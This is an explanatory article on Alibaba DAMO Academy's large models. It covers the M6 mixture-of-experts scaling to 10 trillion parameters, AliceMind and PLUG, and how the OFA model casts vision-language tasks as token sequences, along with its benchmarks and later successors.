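# Alibaba DAMO Academy's OFA model and the 2022 launch of the Tongyi model family

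## Alibaba's large models before OFA

OFA, short for "One For All", is an AI model for images and text that DAMO Academy, the research institute of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, published in February 2022. It performs tasks that earlier systems handled separately, such as describing a photograph, answering a question about it, locating an object in it or producing a picture from a caption. It treats each task as generating a sequence of symbols. In September 2022 Alibaba grouped OFA with two older lines of DAMO models, M6 and AliceMind, under the name Tongyi. The name became much more widely known in April 2023 with the chatbot Tongyi Qianwen, or Qwen. *OFA* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents the model as the latest in the M6 series.

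### Basic concepts

A language model reads and writes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word or part of one, so "unhelpful" might be split into "un", "help" and "ful". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a Transformer, the design used by M6, OFA and OpenAI's GPT-3, each layer has two main parts. Self-attention lets each token's list take in information from other tokens, so in "the cup fell because it stood near the edge", the list for "it" can take in information from "cup". A feed-forward network then processes each list separately. The adjustable numbers inside the layers are called parameters, and training changes them to make the right output more probable.

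Many Transformers have an encoder, which processes the whole input at once, and a decoder, which writes the output one token at a time, using the encoder's result and the tokens already written. In Chinese-to-English translation, the encoder would process the Chinese sentence and the decoder would produce "The", then "cat", then "sleeps". Researchers call this arrangement sequence-to-sequence.

Models are usually trained in two rounds. Pretraining uses a large body of general data and a task that needs no human labelling, such as restoring hidden words in a sentence. Finetuning is a shorter round on one particular task. In *M6*, Lin, Men and colleagues (2021) pretrained a multimodal model, one that handles more than one kind of data, mostly on web material. They then finetuned it to write product descriptions, using about 260,000 product photographs and descriptions from Taobao, Alibaba's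 shopping site. M6 could also answer questions about images. Given a photograph of a man and asked the colour of his helmet, for example, it answered "blue".

### M6 and its corpus

Researchers at Alibaba and Tsinghua University published the M6 paper in March 2021. M6 stands for "MultiModality-to-MultiModality Multitask Mega-transformer". Most multimodal pretraining until then had used English data, so the team first built a Chinese dataset of comparable size. This dataset, M6-Corpus, contained 60.5 million images (1.9 terabytes) and about 112 billion tokens of text (292 gigabytes). Two thirds of the text had no accompanying images and came from encyclopedias, question-and-answer sites, forums and the Common Crawl web archive. Most of the images came from crawled web pages, and the team used the text around each image as its description. The largest earlier Chinese corpus in the paper's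 comparison held 100 gigabytes of text and no images.

At the time, researchers usually fed an image to a Transformer by running an object detector, a separate network that draws boxes around things it recognises, and passing on a description of each box. Lin and colleagues ran a detector on a million shopping photographs. It found fewer than five objects in over 90 percent of them, and the objects often overlapped. They therefore cut each image into a grid of patches, used the image-recognition network ResNet-50 to convert each patch into a list of numbers, and put these in a sequence with the words. On a test of matching product photographs to search queries, the smallest M6 model scored 90.2 percent, against 81.8 percent for InterBERT, a detector-based model of similar size. The two models were also pretrained differently, so the gap cannot be attributed to the patches alone.

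M6 uses a single stack of layers as both encoder and decoder. Image patches and corrupted input text can attend to one another freely, while each position in the output text can attend only to what precedes it. This single design let the team train the model to continue text, write captions, and restore corrupted text with or without an accompanying image.

The smallest version had 327 million parameters and the next had 10 billion. On a Chinese test of questions about images, human judges marked 71.0 percent of the smaller model's answers correct and 74.7 percent of the larger one's. That is a modest gain for a thirtyfold increase in parameters, and with only 200 questions it amounts to about seven more correct answers.

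### From 100 billion to 10 trillion parameters

To go further at a bearable cost the team turned to mixture of experts. An ordinary layer sends every token through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many such networks, the experts, together with a small router that scores them for each token and picks the best few. If x is the token's list of numbers, E_i(x) the output of expert i, p_i(x) the weight from the router and T the set of chosen experts, the layer's output is

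y = Σ p_i(x) · E_i(x), summed over the experts i in T.

The other experts do not process that token. Adding experts therefore increases the number of parameters and the memory needed to store them, but the computation per token stays nearly constant.

The 100-billion-parameter M6 had the same depth and width as the 327-million-parameter version, but each layer had 1,024 experts where the small model had one feed-forward network. Lin and colleagues compared it with the 10-billion-parameter M6, which was dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token. Despite having ten times the parameters, the larger model was slightly worse at predicting text (a log perplexity of 2.297 against 2.253, where lower is better). It reached that level in about half the time, however, even though the dense model had already been trained on plain text.

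In May 2021 Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *M6-T*, took the count past 1 trillion on 480 Nvidia V100 GPUs, the processors commonly used for such training. A practical nuisance with experts is crowding, since the router may send too many tokens to a favourite. The usual remedy is a cap on the tokens that each expert accepts from a batch,

C = (k · T / N) · γ,

where T is now the number of tokens in the batch, N the number of experts, k the number of experts per token and γ a margin, generally 1.25 in these experiments. With 8,000 tokens, 100 experts and k = 1, each expert takes at most 100 tokens, and any surplus skips the layer. Earlier work had added a training penalty to even out the load. The M6 team found that this penalty made results slightly worse, whereas sending each token to two experts instead of one clearly helped. Because choosing several experts one after another is slow,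 they split the experts into groups and had a router choose the best one in every group at the same time, a method they named expert prototyping. The trillion-parameter model trained this way converged about five times faster than an ordinary one of equal size. It ran for only 30,000 steps, however, and the evidence at that scale consists of training curves.

*M6-10T* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reported another tenfold increase in parameters, to about 10 trillion, in October 2021. Training used 512 V100 GPUs and took around ten days. The model has 48 layers, each with 10,240 experts in 80 groups. Each expert is essentially two matrices of 1,024 by 9,984 parameters, so the experts contain 2 × 1,024 × 9,984 × 10,240 × 48 ≈ 10.05 trillion parameters, practically all of the model's total.

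The obstacle here was memory. Ten trillion weights at two bytes each fill 20 terabytes, and training also has to store a gradient for each weight (the direction in which to change it) and the running statistics of the optimizer, the procedure that makes the changes. The team's answer, which they called "Pseudo-to-Real", has two stages:

1. All 48 layers share one set of weights. Each token still passes through 48 layers of computation, but the weights and optimizer statistics take only 1/48 of the space, and the gradients 2/48. This version fitted on 256 GPUs, and a training step took 14 seconds.
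2. The team copied the shared weights into all 48 layers and then let each layer change independently, which the paper calls delinking. At the moment of copying, the full model computes exactly what the shared one did, so training continues from a good position instead of a random one.

The method times the switch by running the second stage briefly, perhaps for half an hour, and running the first stage for the same extra time. Training moves to the second stage when that stage reduces the error faster.

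The delinked model no longer fitted in GPU memory, so the team kept part of it in the host machines' CPU memory and moved weights to the GPUs when a layer needed them. This technique, called CPU offloading, is limited by the slow connection between the two memories. Standard offloading moved every layer out and left GPU memory idle, so the M6 version kept as many layers on the GPUs as would fit. In a trial with a 78-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, offloading 24 of the 48 layers instead of all of them cut the time per step from 89 seconds to 45. A second-stage step for the 10-trillion-parameter model still took about 180 seconds. At these speeds, most of the run's 15,000 steps must have been in the shared stage, while the delinked stage took most of the ten days.

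A controlled test on a 1.4-billion-parameter model suggests that the method saves training time. After the same number of hours, the two-stage model reached a perplexity (lower is better) of 23.6 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 26.8 for the same model trained conventionally and 56.8 for one that kept its weights shared throughout. With longer training it reached 16.5, barely better than an M6 model a quarter of its size, which outperformed it at summarising news. Lin and colleagues tested the 10-trillion-parameter model only on predicting text from M6-Corpus, and they left open whether the gain would carry over to practical tasks.

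### Why the count is not comparable with GPT-3's

DAMO's public announcement made stronger claims. Huanqiu's *达摩院公布多模态大模型M6最新进展 参数已达到10万亿* (2021), a news report of 8 November, called M6 the largest pretrained AI model in the world and put its energy use at 1 percent of GPT-3's for the same parameter scale. By then, M6 was used in more than 40 applications and received over 100 million calls a day. It designed clothes that were sold on Taobao and wrote scripts for virtual shop hosts, though the report does not link these uses to the 10-trillion-parameter version.

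The largest M6 does store ten trillion parameters, but that count is a poor guide to its ability. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters to process every token. In the largest M6, if the router picks one expert per group as in M6-T, a token reaches at most 80 of the 10,240 experts in a layer, less than 1 percent. M6 was also trained with far less computation, which accounts for much of its celebrated efficiency. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) estimates 5.5 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations for the 10-trillion M6. It gives 3,650 petaFLOP/s-days for GPT-3, or about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, nearly sixty times as many. The M6 figure is rough, since the paper gives the identical number for the trillion-parameter version, but the gap is too wide for that to matter.

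Developers of such models now tend to report both the total number of parameters and the number used on a given problem. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026) describes Intern-S1-Pro as having 1 trillion parameters in total and using 8 of its 512 experts, or about 22 billion parameters, on a given problem. Competition over size alone had cooled long before then. Ding and Xiao date the change to Chinchilla, a model from the British laboratory DeepMind, which showed that more training data may matter as much as more parameters.

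### AliceMind and PLUG

DAMO's language researchers built separate models for different purposes, whereas M6 was a single design at growing sizes. Their collection, AliceMind, came from the academy's Machine Intelligence laboratory and appeared in March 2021, according to Alibaba's project page. It included StructBERT, which was for understanding text and learned partly from the order of words and sentences; PALM, which generated text; and VECO, which worked across languages. AliceMind focused mainly on language, but it overlapped with M6 in including StructVBERT, a model for images and text.

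PLUG, the largest of the set, combined two of these models. Its developers first trained a 24-layer StructBERT encoder, then used it to build a PALM encoder-decoder with 24 encoder layers, 6 decoder layers and 27 billion parameters in total. Cyzone's copy of DAMO's model description, *PLUG预训练生成模型-中文-27B*, lists about 300 billion characters of training text from sources such as Chinese Wikipedia and Common Crawl. The model could write fiction or answer general-knowledge questions without finetuning, and it could be finetuned to classify or label text.

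PLUG clearly dates from 2021. Ding and Xiao place its release on 19 April of that year, and Alibaba's notes for the model give benchmark results from the following day, although the project page lists it under 1 September 2022. Huanqiu reported in November 2021 that DAMO had raised PLUG to 2 trillion parameters, but the version that Alibaba documented and offered for download has 27 billion.

PLUG's developers had planned to train it for 120 days on 128 Nvidia A100 GPUs but stopped after 35 days. Even so, by Ding and Xiao's estimates, this 27-billion-parameter model received more than six times as much computation as the 10-trillion-parameter M6.

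### Vision-language models at the start of 2022

Increasing the size of models for images and text had done little to make them easier to adapt to new uses. M6 worked without an object detector, but many leading systems still depended on one. A detector adds a slow step before the main model starts, and Wang and colleagues observe that it usually fails on images outside the range of objects it was trained to recognise.

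Another limitation was the need for separate output layers. Researchers would pretrain a model on one set of tasks, then attach a new output layer for each later task. For example, question answering used a layer that scored a fixed list of possible answers, while choosing a region of an image required a different layer. Such a model cannot attempt a task without a layer trained for it, which hinders zero-shot use (use without finetuning for the task). M6 had the same problem, and its developers had to add new input and output layers during finetuning to make it generate images.

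Some groups had already tried to express every task as text generation, but their models were less accurate than conventional ones. On VQAv2, a standard English test of answering questions about images, one such model, VL-T5, scored 70.3, while VinVL, a conventional model built around a strong object detector, scored 76.6. These unified models also could not produce images.

The best scores on that test came from models with very large training sets. Google's SimVLM scored 80.3 after pretraining on 1.8 billion image-text pairs, and Microsoft's Florence scored 80.4 after pretraining on 900 million. Neither company released its dataset, so other laboratories could not repeat the work or easily build on it. Wang and colleagues used only public datasets, with about 20 million pairs, one ninetieth as many as SimVLM, and aimed to do without both the detector and the added layers.

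## How OFA turns every task into one sequence of tokens

Wang and colleagues set three requirements for a general model, and meeting them means doing without a detector or added output layers. The model should be task-agnostic, using a single format for every task in pretraining, finetuning and zero-shot use. It should be modality-agnostic, representing inputs and outputs the same way for all kinds of data. It should also be task-comprehensive, training on enough different tasks for its abilities to carry over to new ones.

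To meet the task-agnostic requirement, the team gave OFA a written instruction with each input, such as "What does the image describe?", and had it generate a sequence as its answer every time. To make it modality-agnostic, they used a single Transformer whose vocabulary covers words, images and locations. For comprehensiveness, they pretrained it on eight tasks together. They also ruled out adding trainable components for a particular task or kind of data after pretraining. This rule still allows the image-only parts that OFA has from the start, so it is looser than "modality-agnostic" may suggest.

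### Reading images and text

One of those parts is the first three blocks of a ResNet, the type of image-recognition network that M6 also used. These blocks convert each patch of 16 by 16 pixels into a list of numbers, so an image of 480 by 480 pixels becomes 30 × 30 = 900 lists. The team trained the ResNet together with the Transformer.

OFA splits text into tokens with byte-pair encoding, which starts from very small units and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. The encoder then processes the image patches and text tokens as one sequence, so self-attention can connect the word "blouse" directly with the patches that show a blouse.

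Self-attention alone ignores order, so a Transformer needs separate information about positions. OFA uses one set of position signals for text and another for images. It also adjusts attention based on how far apart two items are, measured along the sequence for words and both horizontally and vertically for image patches. Unlike M6, which used a single stack of layers, OFA has a separate encoder and decoder. Each decoder layer has an additional attention step, cross-attention, which lets the decoder use the encoder's output as it generates its own.

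### One vocabulary for words, images and locations

A decoder outputs one item at a time from a fixed list. This suits words but not pixels or coordinates, so OFA needs a way to express those as tokens too.

To generate images, OFA uses VQGAN, a separate network that compresses a picture into a grid of cells and replaces each cell with the number of the closest entry in a fixed codebook. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels, which has 196,608 colour values, becomes 16 × 16 = 256 codes. OFA learns to generate these codes, and VQGAN's decoder turns them back into pixels. OFA receives input images as ResNet features instead of codes.

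OFA represents an object's location as a box around it, given by the coordinates of the box's top left and bottom right corners. It divides the width and height of the image into equal steps, called bins, and has a token for each bin number. The idea came from Pix2seq, a 2021 object-detection model. Horizontal and vertical coordinates use the same tokens, and their order shows which is which.

The team's published code (OFA-Sys, 2022) defaults to 8,192 image codes and 1,000 location tokens, and adds them all to the vocabulary of word pieces. The decoder's single output layer scores every token in this vocabulary and shares its weights with the table that converts incoming tokens into lists of numbers. OFA therefore uses the same weights to read a location token in a question about part of an image as it does to write that token in an answer.

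### From a phrase to four location tokens

In visual grounding, for example, the model must find the region of an image that a phrase describes. The OFA-Sys documentation includes a sample from RefCOCO, a dataset that pairs phrases with objects in photographs. The phrase is "A woman in a white blouse holding a glass of wine," and the correct box runs from (230.79, 121.75) to (423.66, 463.06), in pixels from the top left corner. The sample does not give the photograph's dimensions, so the calculation below assumes 640 by 480 pixels.

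1. The software resizes the photograph to 512 by 512 pixels, and the ResNet converts it into 32 × 32 = 1,024 lists of numbers.
2. The software inserts the phrase into the instruction "Which region does the text … describe?" and splits the result into tokens.
3. The encoder processes the patches and the instruction together.
4. The decoder generates four location tokens, for the left, top, right and bottom edges of the box.

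To train the model, the software must first turn the correct box into tokens. The published code for this task, whose header carries a Facebook copyright notice, uses the rule

bin = round(999 · coordinate / image size),

where the image size is the width for horizontal coordinates and the height for vertical ones. The factor is 999 because the 1,000 bins run from 0 to 999. Resizing stretches the box along with the picture and so leaves these fractions unchanged. For the woman in the white blouse the rule gives:

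- left: 999 × 230.79 / 640 = 360.2, so bin 360
- top: 999 × 121.75 / 480 = 253.4, so bin 253
- right: 999 × 423.66 / 640 = 661.3, so bin 661
- bottom: 999 × 463.06 / 480 = 963.7, so bin 964

The target is the sequence 360, 253, 661, 964. Converting it back gives the corners (230.6, 121.6) and (423.5, 463.2), with each coordinate within a fifth of a pixel of the original. Rounding moves an edge of the box in this photograph by at most about a third of a pixel, so 1,000 bins are more than enough for ordinary-sized pictures.

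Earlier systems typically ranked boxes proposed by a detector, so they could not find an object the detector had missed. OFA generates the box directly, one token at a time, so its choice of the right edge can depend on where it has already put the left one.

### Eight pretraining tasks

The team pretrained OFA on eight tasks, including visual grounding. Five combine images and language, two use only images, and one uses only text.

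| Task | Text input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | "Which region does the text … describe?" | Four location tokens |
| Grounded captioning | "What does the region describe? region: …", with four location tokens | Description of the region |
| Image-text matching | "Does the image describe … ?" | "Yes" or "No" |
| Image captioning | "What does the image describe?" | Caption |
| Visual question answering | The question itself | Answer |
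| Object detection | "What are the objects in the image?" | Location tokens and a label for each object |
| Image infilling | "What is the image in the middle part?" | Image codes for the hidden centre |
| Text infilling | A passage with parts hidden | The restored text |

Grounded captioning is the reverse of visual grounding, so a single phrase and its box can be used to train the model on both. For image-text matching, the team used an original image-caption pair as a "Yes" example and replaced the caption with a random one to make a "No" example.

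Later tasks get instructions in the same style. To produce a picture, OFA receives "What is the complete image? caption: …", and to judge a film review, it receives a question about whether the text's sentiment is positive or negative. The instruction does not always identify the task, however. Wang and colleagues used the same question, "What does the image describe?", for writing captions and for sorting photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. They finetuned OFA separately for each use, and that training, along with a restriction on the permitted answers, makes one version write a sentence and the other a category name. "One For All" therefore describes a shared design and pretrained model, which the team finetuned separately for each main benchmark.

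### One loss for all of them

A loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct output, and training reduces it. OFA's loss is

L = −Σ log P_θ(y_i | y_<i, x, s), summed over i from 1 to |y|.

Here x is the input, such as an image, and s is the instruction. The correct output is the sequence y, which has |y| tokens. The token at position i is y_i, and y_<i is all the tokens before it. P_θ is the probability that the model, with parameters θ, assigns to the correct token given everything after the bar.

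Suppose that in the grounding example the model gives the four correct location tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8. Multiplied together, these make 0.05, the probability of the whole box. The loss is −log 0.05, or about 3.0 with natural logarithms. It would be zero if the model were certain of every correct token. (The actual code also adds a token that marks the end of the sequence.)

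The same loss formula works for a caption, an answer or a grid of image codes, because each is a sequence of tokens from the shared vocabulary and the decoder always predicts the next one. Conventional systems often need one loss for choosing a category and another for placing a box, and their designers have to decide how much weight to give each.

The formula's simplicity is a drawback for locations, because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct token and not on how the rest is distributed. If the right bin is 360, a model that puts its remaining probability on bin 361 incurs the same loss as one that puts it on bin 900, although the first box would be nearly perfect and the second badly wrong. OFA therefore has to learn from examples that neighbouring bin numbers represent neighbouring positions.

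When finetuning OFA for captioning and image generation, the team followed training on this loss with a second round that directly rewarded high scores on an automatic measure of quality.

### Training data

Wang and colleagues list the following amounts of pretraining data and how many samples of each kind go into each batch, the group of examples the model processes before each parameter update.

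| Data | Amount | Samples per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Images with captions | 15.25 million samples | 2,048 for these three kinds together |
| Images with questions and answers | 2.92 million samples | |
| Image regions with descriptions | 3.20 million samples | |
| Images with labelled objects | 3.00 million samples | 256 |
| Images alone, for infilling | 36.27 million images | 256 |
| Text alone | About 140 GB | 512 |

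Two thirds of each batch combined images with language. Training lasted at least 300,000 steps, enough to go through the captions, questions and regions about 29 times on average but through the unlabelled images only about twice. Each update drew on all the kinds of data, so the model learned the tasks together rather than one after another.

The "20 million pairs" in the paper's abstract are the top three rows, which add up to 21.37 million. More than a quarter of these are questions with answers or regions with descriptions, largely from datasets that people had annotated for research. Some are the training portions of benchmarks on which the team later tested OFA, including VQAv2 and RefCOCO. Wang and colleagues removed every image that appears in the validation and test sets of the later tasks, but OFA was still pretrained on the tasks themselves, with good labels. SimVLM's pairs were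 mostly weakly labelled, so the difference in number exaggerates how little OFA's training required. The count also leaves out the 36 million unlabelled images, the labelled objects and the text.

The 2.92 million question samples refer to only about 178,000 images, and the 3.20 million region samples to only about 131,000. Many of the region descriptions come from Visual Genome, a dataset in which people described parts of photographs. The team put regions larger than 16,384 pixels, the area of a 128-by-128 square, into the captioning data and smaller ones into the grounding data, to train the model on fine detail.

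### Five sizes

The team made OFA in sizes that other laboratories could run. Even the largest has less than a tenth as many parameters as the 10-billion-parameter M6.

| Version | Parameters | Encoder layers | Decoder layers | Image size in pretraining (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 33 million | 4 | 4 | 256 × 256 |
| Medium | 93 million | 4 | 4 | 256 × 256 |
| Base | 182 million | 6 | 6 | 384 × 384 |
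| Large | 472 million | 12 | 12 | 480 × 480 |
| Huge | 930 million | 24 | 12 | 480 × 480 |

The larger versions also represent each token with more numbers, from 256 in Tiny to 1,280 in Huge, and use a deeper ResNet. To save computation, the team trained Large and Huge on smaller images first, then switched to full-size ones.

All five sizes started the multimodal training from pretrained language models. Base and Large used most of the weights of BART, an encoder-decoder model trained to restore corrupted text. For the other three sizes, the team first trained its own language models using BART's method. Wang and colleagues report that this starting point mattered a good deal in preliminary experiments. OFA's ability with text therefore comes partly from training not counted in the 20 million pairs or the 140 GB.

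### Keeping answers within a permitted set

When a task has a fixed set of answers, a model that generates freely may generate something outside the set. It also wastes computation by scoring the full vocabulary when only a few tokens could be right. The usual remedy is an output layer with one position per answer, but OFA's rules don't allow this.

Wang and colleagues used a prefix tree, or trie, instead. Every path from its root to an end point spells out one permitted answer, token by token. At each step the software looks up which tokens can continue a permitted answer and sets the scores of all others to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero.

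The simplest case is visual entailment, in which the model judges whether a statement follows from an image and its caption. In one sample from OFA-Sys, the caption mentions a man in pink chewing a toothpick on the subway, and the statement adds that he is wearing gold and that the toothpick is wooden. The dataset labels this "neutral" because the statement may or may not be true. OFA replaces the labels "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction" with "yes", "maybe" and "no", so its tree has three branches. If the decoder's raw scores for these words are 1, 2 and 0, their probabilities become 24, 67 and 9 percent, because the scores of the thousands of other tokens are ignored.

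For VQAv2, the tree holds the 3,129 most frequent answers, some of them several tokens long. If "baseball bat" and "baseball glove" were the only permitted answers beginning with "baseball", the model would have to follow that word with "bat" or "glove". The team applied the same restriction when calculating the loss in finetuning, so the model was trained on the same limited choices it would have in the test. The tree improved results only slightly. Without it, the Base version scored between about 0.2 and 0.5 points lower on five tests.

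With this restriction, OFA, like a conventional classifier, cannot give an answer outside the list, but changing OFA's list requires no new layer. Finding the best answer on the list can still take a lot of computation. The faster method is beam search, which keeps only a few of the most promising partial answers at each step. OFA-Sys reports that this takes about 16 GPU hours for the VQAv2 test set. Calculating the probability of every candidate answer to every question took around 1,000 GPU hours and raised the released model's accuracy from 79.48 to 80.02 percent, the figure that the team set out to reproduce from its paper.

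## What OFA's experiments showed and what the team built next

When Wang and colleagues published OFA, it had the best reported scores on several standard tests that combine images with language. The table lists its main results, all after finetuning, alongside those of the strongest competing model in their comparison, as of the first half of 2022.

| Test | Task and measure | OFA | Strongest rival |
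|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | Answering questions about photographs (accuracy) | 82.0 | Florence, 80.4 |
| SNLI-VE | Judging whether a statement follows from an image (accuracy) | 91.2 | SimVLM, 86.3 |
| COCO captions | Describing photographs (CIDEr) | 145.3 | SimVLM, 143.3 |
| COCO captions, after reinforcement learning | The same | 154.9 | LEMON, 145.5 |
| RefCOCO testA | Locating what a phrase describes (accuracy) | 94.03 | UNICORN, 90.42 |
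| ImageNet | Sorting photographs into 1,000 categories (accuracy) | 85.6 | BEiT, 86.3 |
| COCO image generation | Producing pictures from captions (FID, lower is better) | 10.5 | GLIDE, 12.2 |

The last two rows come from the Large version and the others from Huge.

VQAv2 scores an answer by how many of ten people gave the same one. OFA's accuracy rose with model size, from 70.4 for Tiny to 78.1 for Base, 80.5 for Large and 82.0 for Huge. Large was level with Florence and SimVLM (80.3), and even Tiny matched VL-T5. OFA's pretraining data included VQAv2's training questions, so both the choice of data and the design contributed to its lead.

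On RefCOCO, a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. This standard is lenient, since a box of exactly the right size can be a third of its width too far to one side and still pass. OFA scored 94.03 on testA, where the phrases describe people, and 88.44 on testB, where they describe other things. It beat UNICORN, another model that generates its answers, by 3.6 points on testA and by 6.7 on testA of the harder RefCOCO+.

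OFA also performed about as well as specialised models on tests that involve only images or only text. On ImageNet it came just behind BEiT and MAE (85.9), two models that learn from images by restoring hidden parts. On six tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language tests, it equalled or slightly beat the language model RoBERTa. The largest gap was on RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. OFA scored 91.0, RoBERTa 86.6 and SimVLM 63.9. OFA started from a pretrained language model, which probably explains much of its advantage over other multimodal models. The team picked its best GLUE results on the development set after trying several training settings, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

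### How fair the comparisons were

In image captioning, OFA led SimVLM by two points on CIDEr, which counts the word sequences that a caption shares with human descriptions of the same photograph and gives more weight to the rarer ones. But SimVLM scored higher on METEOR, which also accepts synonyms (33.7 against 31.8), and on SPICE, which compares the objects, properties and relations in the captions (25.4 against 24.8).

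OFA's higher CIDEr score, 154.9, came after a second round of training that used CIDEr itself as the reward. SimVLM's developers reported no such round, so the proper comparison is with LEMON, which had one and reached 145.5. The extra training raised OFA's CIDEr score by almost 7 percent but its METEOR score by only about 2 percent, so some of the CIDEr gain came from fitting that metric. OFA's METEOR score rose to 32.5, still below SimVLM's.

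OFA's lead on SNLI-VE is less convincing. The test's makers adapted a language test in which people had judged statements against a written caption, replacing each caption with the photograph it described. Wang and colleagues gave OFA both the photograph and the caption, so it had the text on which the original labels were based. They do not say what the rival models were given, but the scores suggest that most were given only the photograph. OFA's Tiny version trailed the rival model METER by seven points on VQAv2 but beat it by four on SNLI-VE, scoring 85.2. The caption is the obvious explanation, because a small model is unlikely to be so much better than METER at one kind of visual reasoning and so much worse at another.

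OFA's image generation score is also hard to compare with those of other models. The measure, FID, compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones, here using 30,000 captions from COCO. The team finetuned OFA on COCO's training pictures for about 50 rounds, then trained it for another 5,000 steps to raise its score from CLIP, an OpenAI network that rates how well a picture matches a text. For each test caption, OFA produced 24 pictures and CLIP chose the best. OpenAI's GLIDE had no training on COCO, so its 12.2 measures a more general ability than OFA's 10.5. DALL-E, which scored 27.5, had no training on COCO either, although its developers chose from 512 pictures per caption.

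The team also reported CLIP's ratings of the pictures, which were 34.4 for OFA and 34.3 for Microsoft's NÜWA. OFA's lead is negligible, especially since CLIP had helped to train it and had selected its pictures.

Wang and colleagues also compared individual pictures and found that only OFA could depict three imaginary scenes. For this comparison, they had to use the public version of GLIDE, which has about 385 million parameters. The version that scored 12.2 has 3.5 billion, plus another 1.5 billion for enlarging the pictures.

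### Whether the tasks help one another

One argument for training on many tasks together is that each may improve the others. To test this, Wang and colleagues pretrained the Base version for 250,000 steps, then repeated the training, leaving out one task or pair of tasks each time. They finetuned each model in the same way, without the reinforcement-learning round for captions.

| Pretraining | Captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 | ImageNet | Image generation (FID, lower is better) |
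|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 135.6 | 76.0 | 82.2 | 20.8 |
| Without text infilling | 134.8 | 75.6 | 83.2 | 20.3 |
| Without image infilling | 136.3 | 76.3 | 81.8 | 23.2 |
| Without object detection | 133.3 | 75.4 | 81.4 | 20.9 |
| Without visual grounding and grounded captioning | 134.2 | 75.5 | 82.0 | 21.2 |

Object detection was the most useful training task. Leaving it out made all four results worse and lowered the captioning score by 2.3 points. Grounding and grounded captioning also improved all four results, but by less. Learning to locate objects apparently helps a model describe them and answer questions about them.

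The two infilling tasks involved a trade-off. Image infilling teaches the decoder to write image codes, which improved generated pictures considerably, but the model wrote slightly worse captions and answers. Text infilling did the reverse: it helped with captions and questions but cost a full point on ImageNet and made the pictures slightly worse. (In their discussion, Wang and colleagues credit image infilling with a gain of 1.0 on ImageNet, but their own figures give 0.4.)

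The pretraining tasks therefore interfere with one another as well as help, and a task's benefit depends on whether it resembles the later use. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of the detection task from the benefit of its labels, because removing the task also removed three million images in which people had marked the objects. It also understates the importance of text, because Base started every run from BART's weights and so always had BART's language training. The team reports one result per setting, with no repeat runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

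### New tasks without finetuning

OFA was much weaker without finetuning. On the six GLUE tasks, OFA-Base generally did slightly better than Uni-Perceiver, an earlier unified model, though on one task it scored 37.3 against Uni-Perceiver's 49.6. Both models scored below 60 percent accuracy on tasks that compare two sentences. The team's explanation is that the pretraining data contained no sentence pairs. On SNLI-VE, OFA-Base scored 49 percent without finetuning and 89 percent with it.

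Wang and colleagues also found that a slight change to the wording of an instruction could alter performance drastically, and that getting the best result might mean searching a large pool of candidate wordings. This weakens the case for using instructions to give the model new tasks, because a user with a truly new task has no labelled examples for comparing wordings.

The evidence that OFA can handle new tasks consists of examples. In one task, called grounded question answering, OFA receives a question and the location tokens of a region. Asked for the colour of the car in one region of a street scene, it answered "tan", and for another region, "gray". Pretraining had included questions about whole images and descriptions of regions, but no questions about regions, so the model had combined two skills. OFA also answered questions about drawings and found characters in cartoon pictures,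 though its pretraining questions had used only real photographs. The team judged these results satisfactory but gave no success rate, so it is unclear how often OFA succeeds at these tasks.

Wang and colleagues did not discuss misuse or safety in the preprint, although they released the models publicly and OFA could generate pictures from any caption. Neither subject appears in the abstract of the version they presented in July 2022 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

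### OFASys and a single model for many tasks

OFA's best scores came from separately finetuned copies of the model. The team next wanted to see how well one set of weights could handle every task. In December 2022, *OFASys* (Bai, Men and colleagues, 2022) introduced software for training such models. Eight of OFA's ten authors worked on it. The original OFA code mixed the logic of all its tasks, so adding another was laborious. In OFASys, a researcher defines a task in a single line, with labelled slots for the data. A captioning task, for example, has an image slot, the question "what does the image describe?", an arrow and a text slot. The software then chooses the matching components to prepare the data, run the model and calculate the loss.

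The system came with 23 example tasks and seven kinds of data: text, images, audio, video, human motion, structured data such as tables, and bounding boxes. Starting from OFA Base, the team used the system to train OFA+ on 17 of these tasks together. They built a dense version with 270 million parameters and a mixture-of-experts version with 455 million. In the mixture-of-experts version, the kind of data determines which feed-forward network processes it, whereas the M6 models used a router to choose the experts.

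The team compared both versions with 15 separately finetuned models, one for each task, of 186 million parameters each. On average, the dense version reached 91 percent of the separate models' performance and the mixture-of-experts version 95 percent. The mixture-of-experts version scored 71.7 on VQAv2 and 79.0 on ImageNet, compared with 77.3 and 83.3 for the separate models. It was worse than the separate model on all 15 tasks, while the dense version was better on only one, summarising news. The mixture-of-experts version has 455 million parameters, 16 percent of the separate models' total, which is a real saving for someone who needs all 15 tasks, but for a single task it is larger and less accurate than a separate model.

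These results and OFA's ablations suggest that broad pretraining was useful at this scale but did not remove the need for finetuning. The model's size may partly explain the loss, and the team's later models were many times larger.

### ONE-PEACE and Qwen-VL

Two models from 2023 departed from OFA's design in different ways. *ONE-PEACE* describes a 4-billion-parameter model for images, audio and language. The model has an adapter for each kind of data and a shared encoder that combines them, but no decoder. Its developers used only two pretraining tasks, compared with OFA's eight, and both work for any kind of data. The model produces representations, which are lists of numbers that capture what an input contains. To turn these into sentences or boxes, it needs an added component of the kind OFA's rules excluded.

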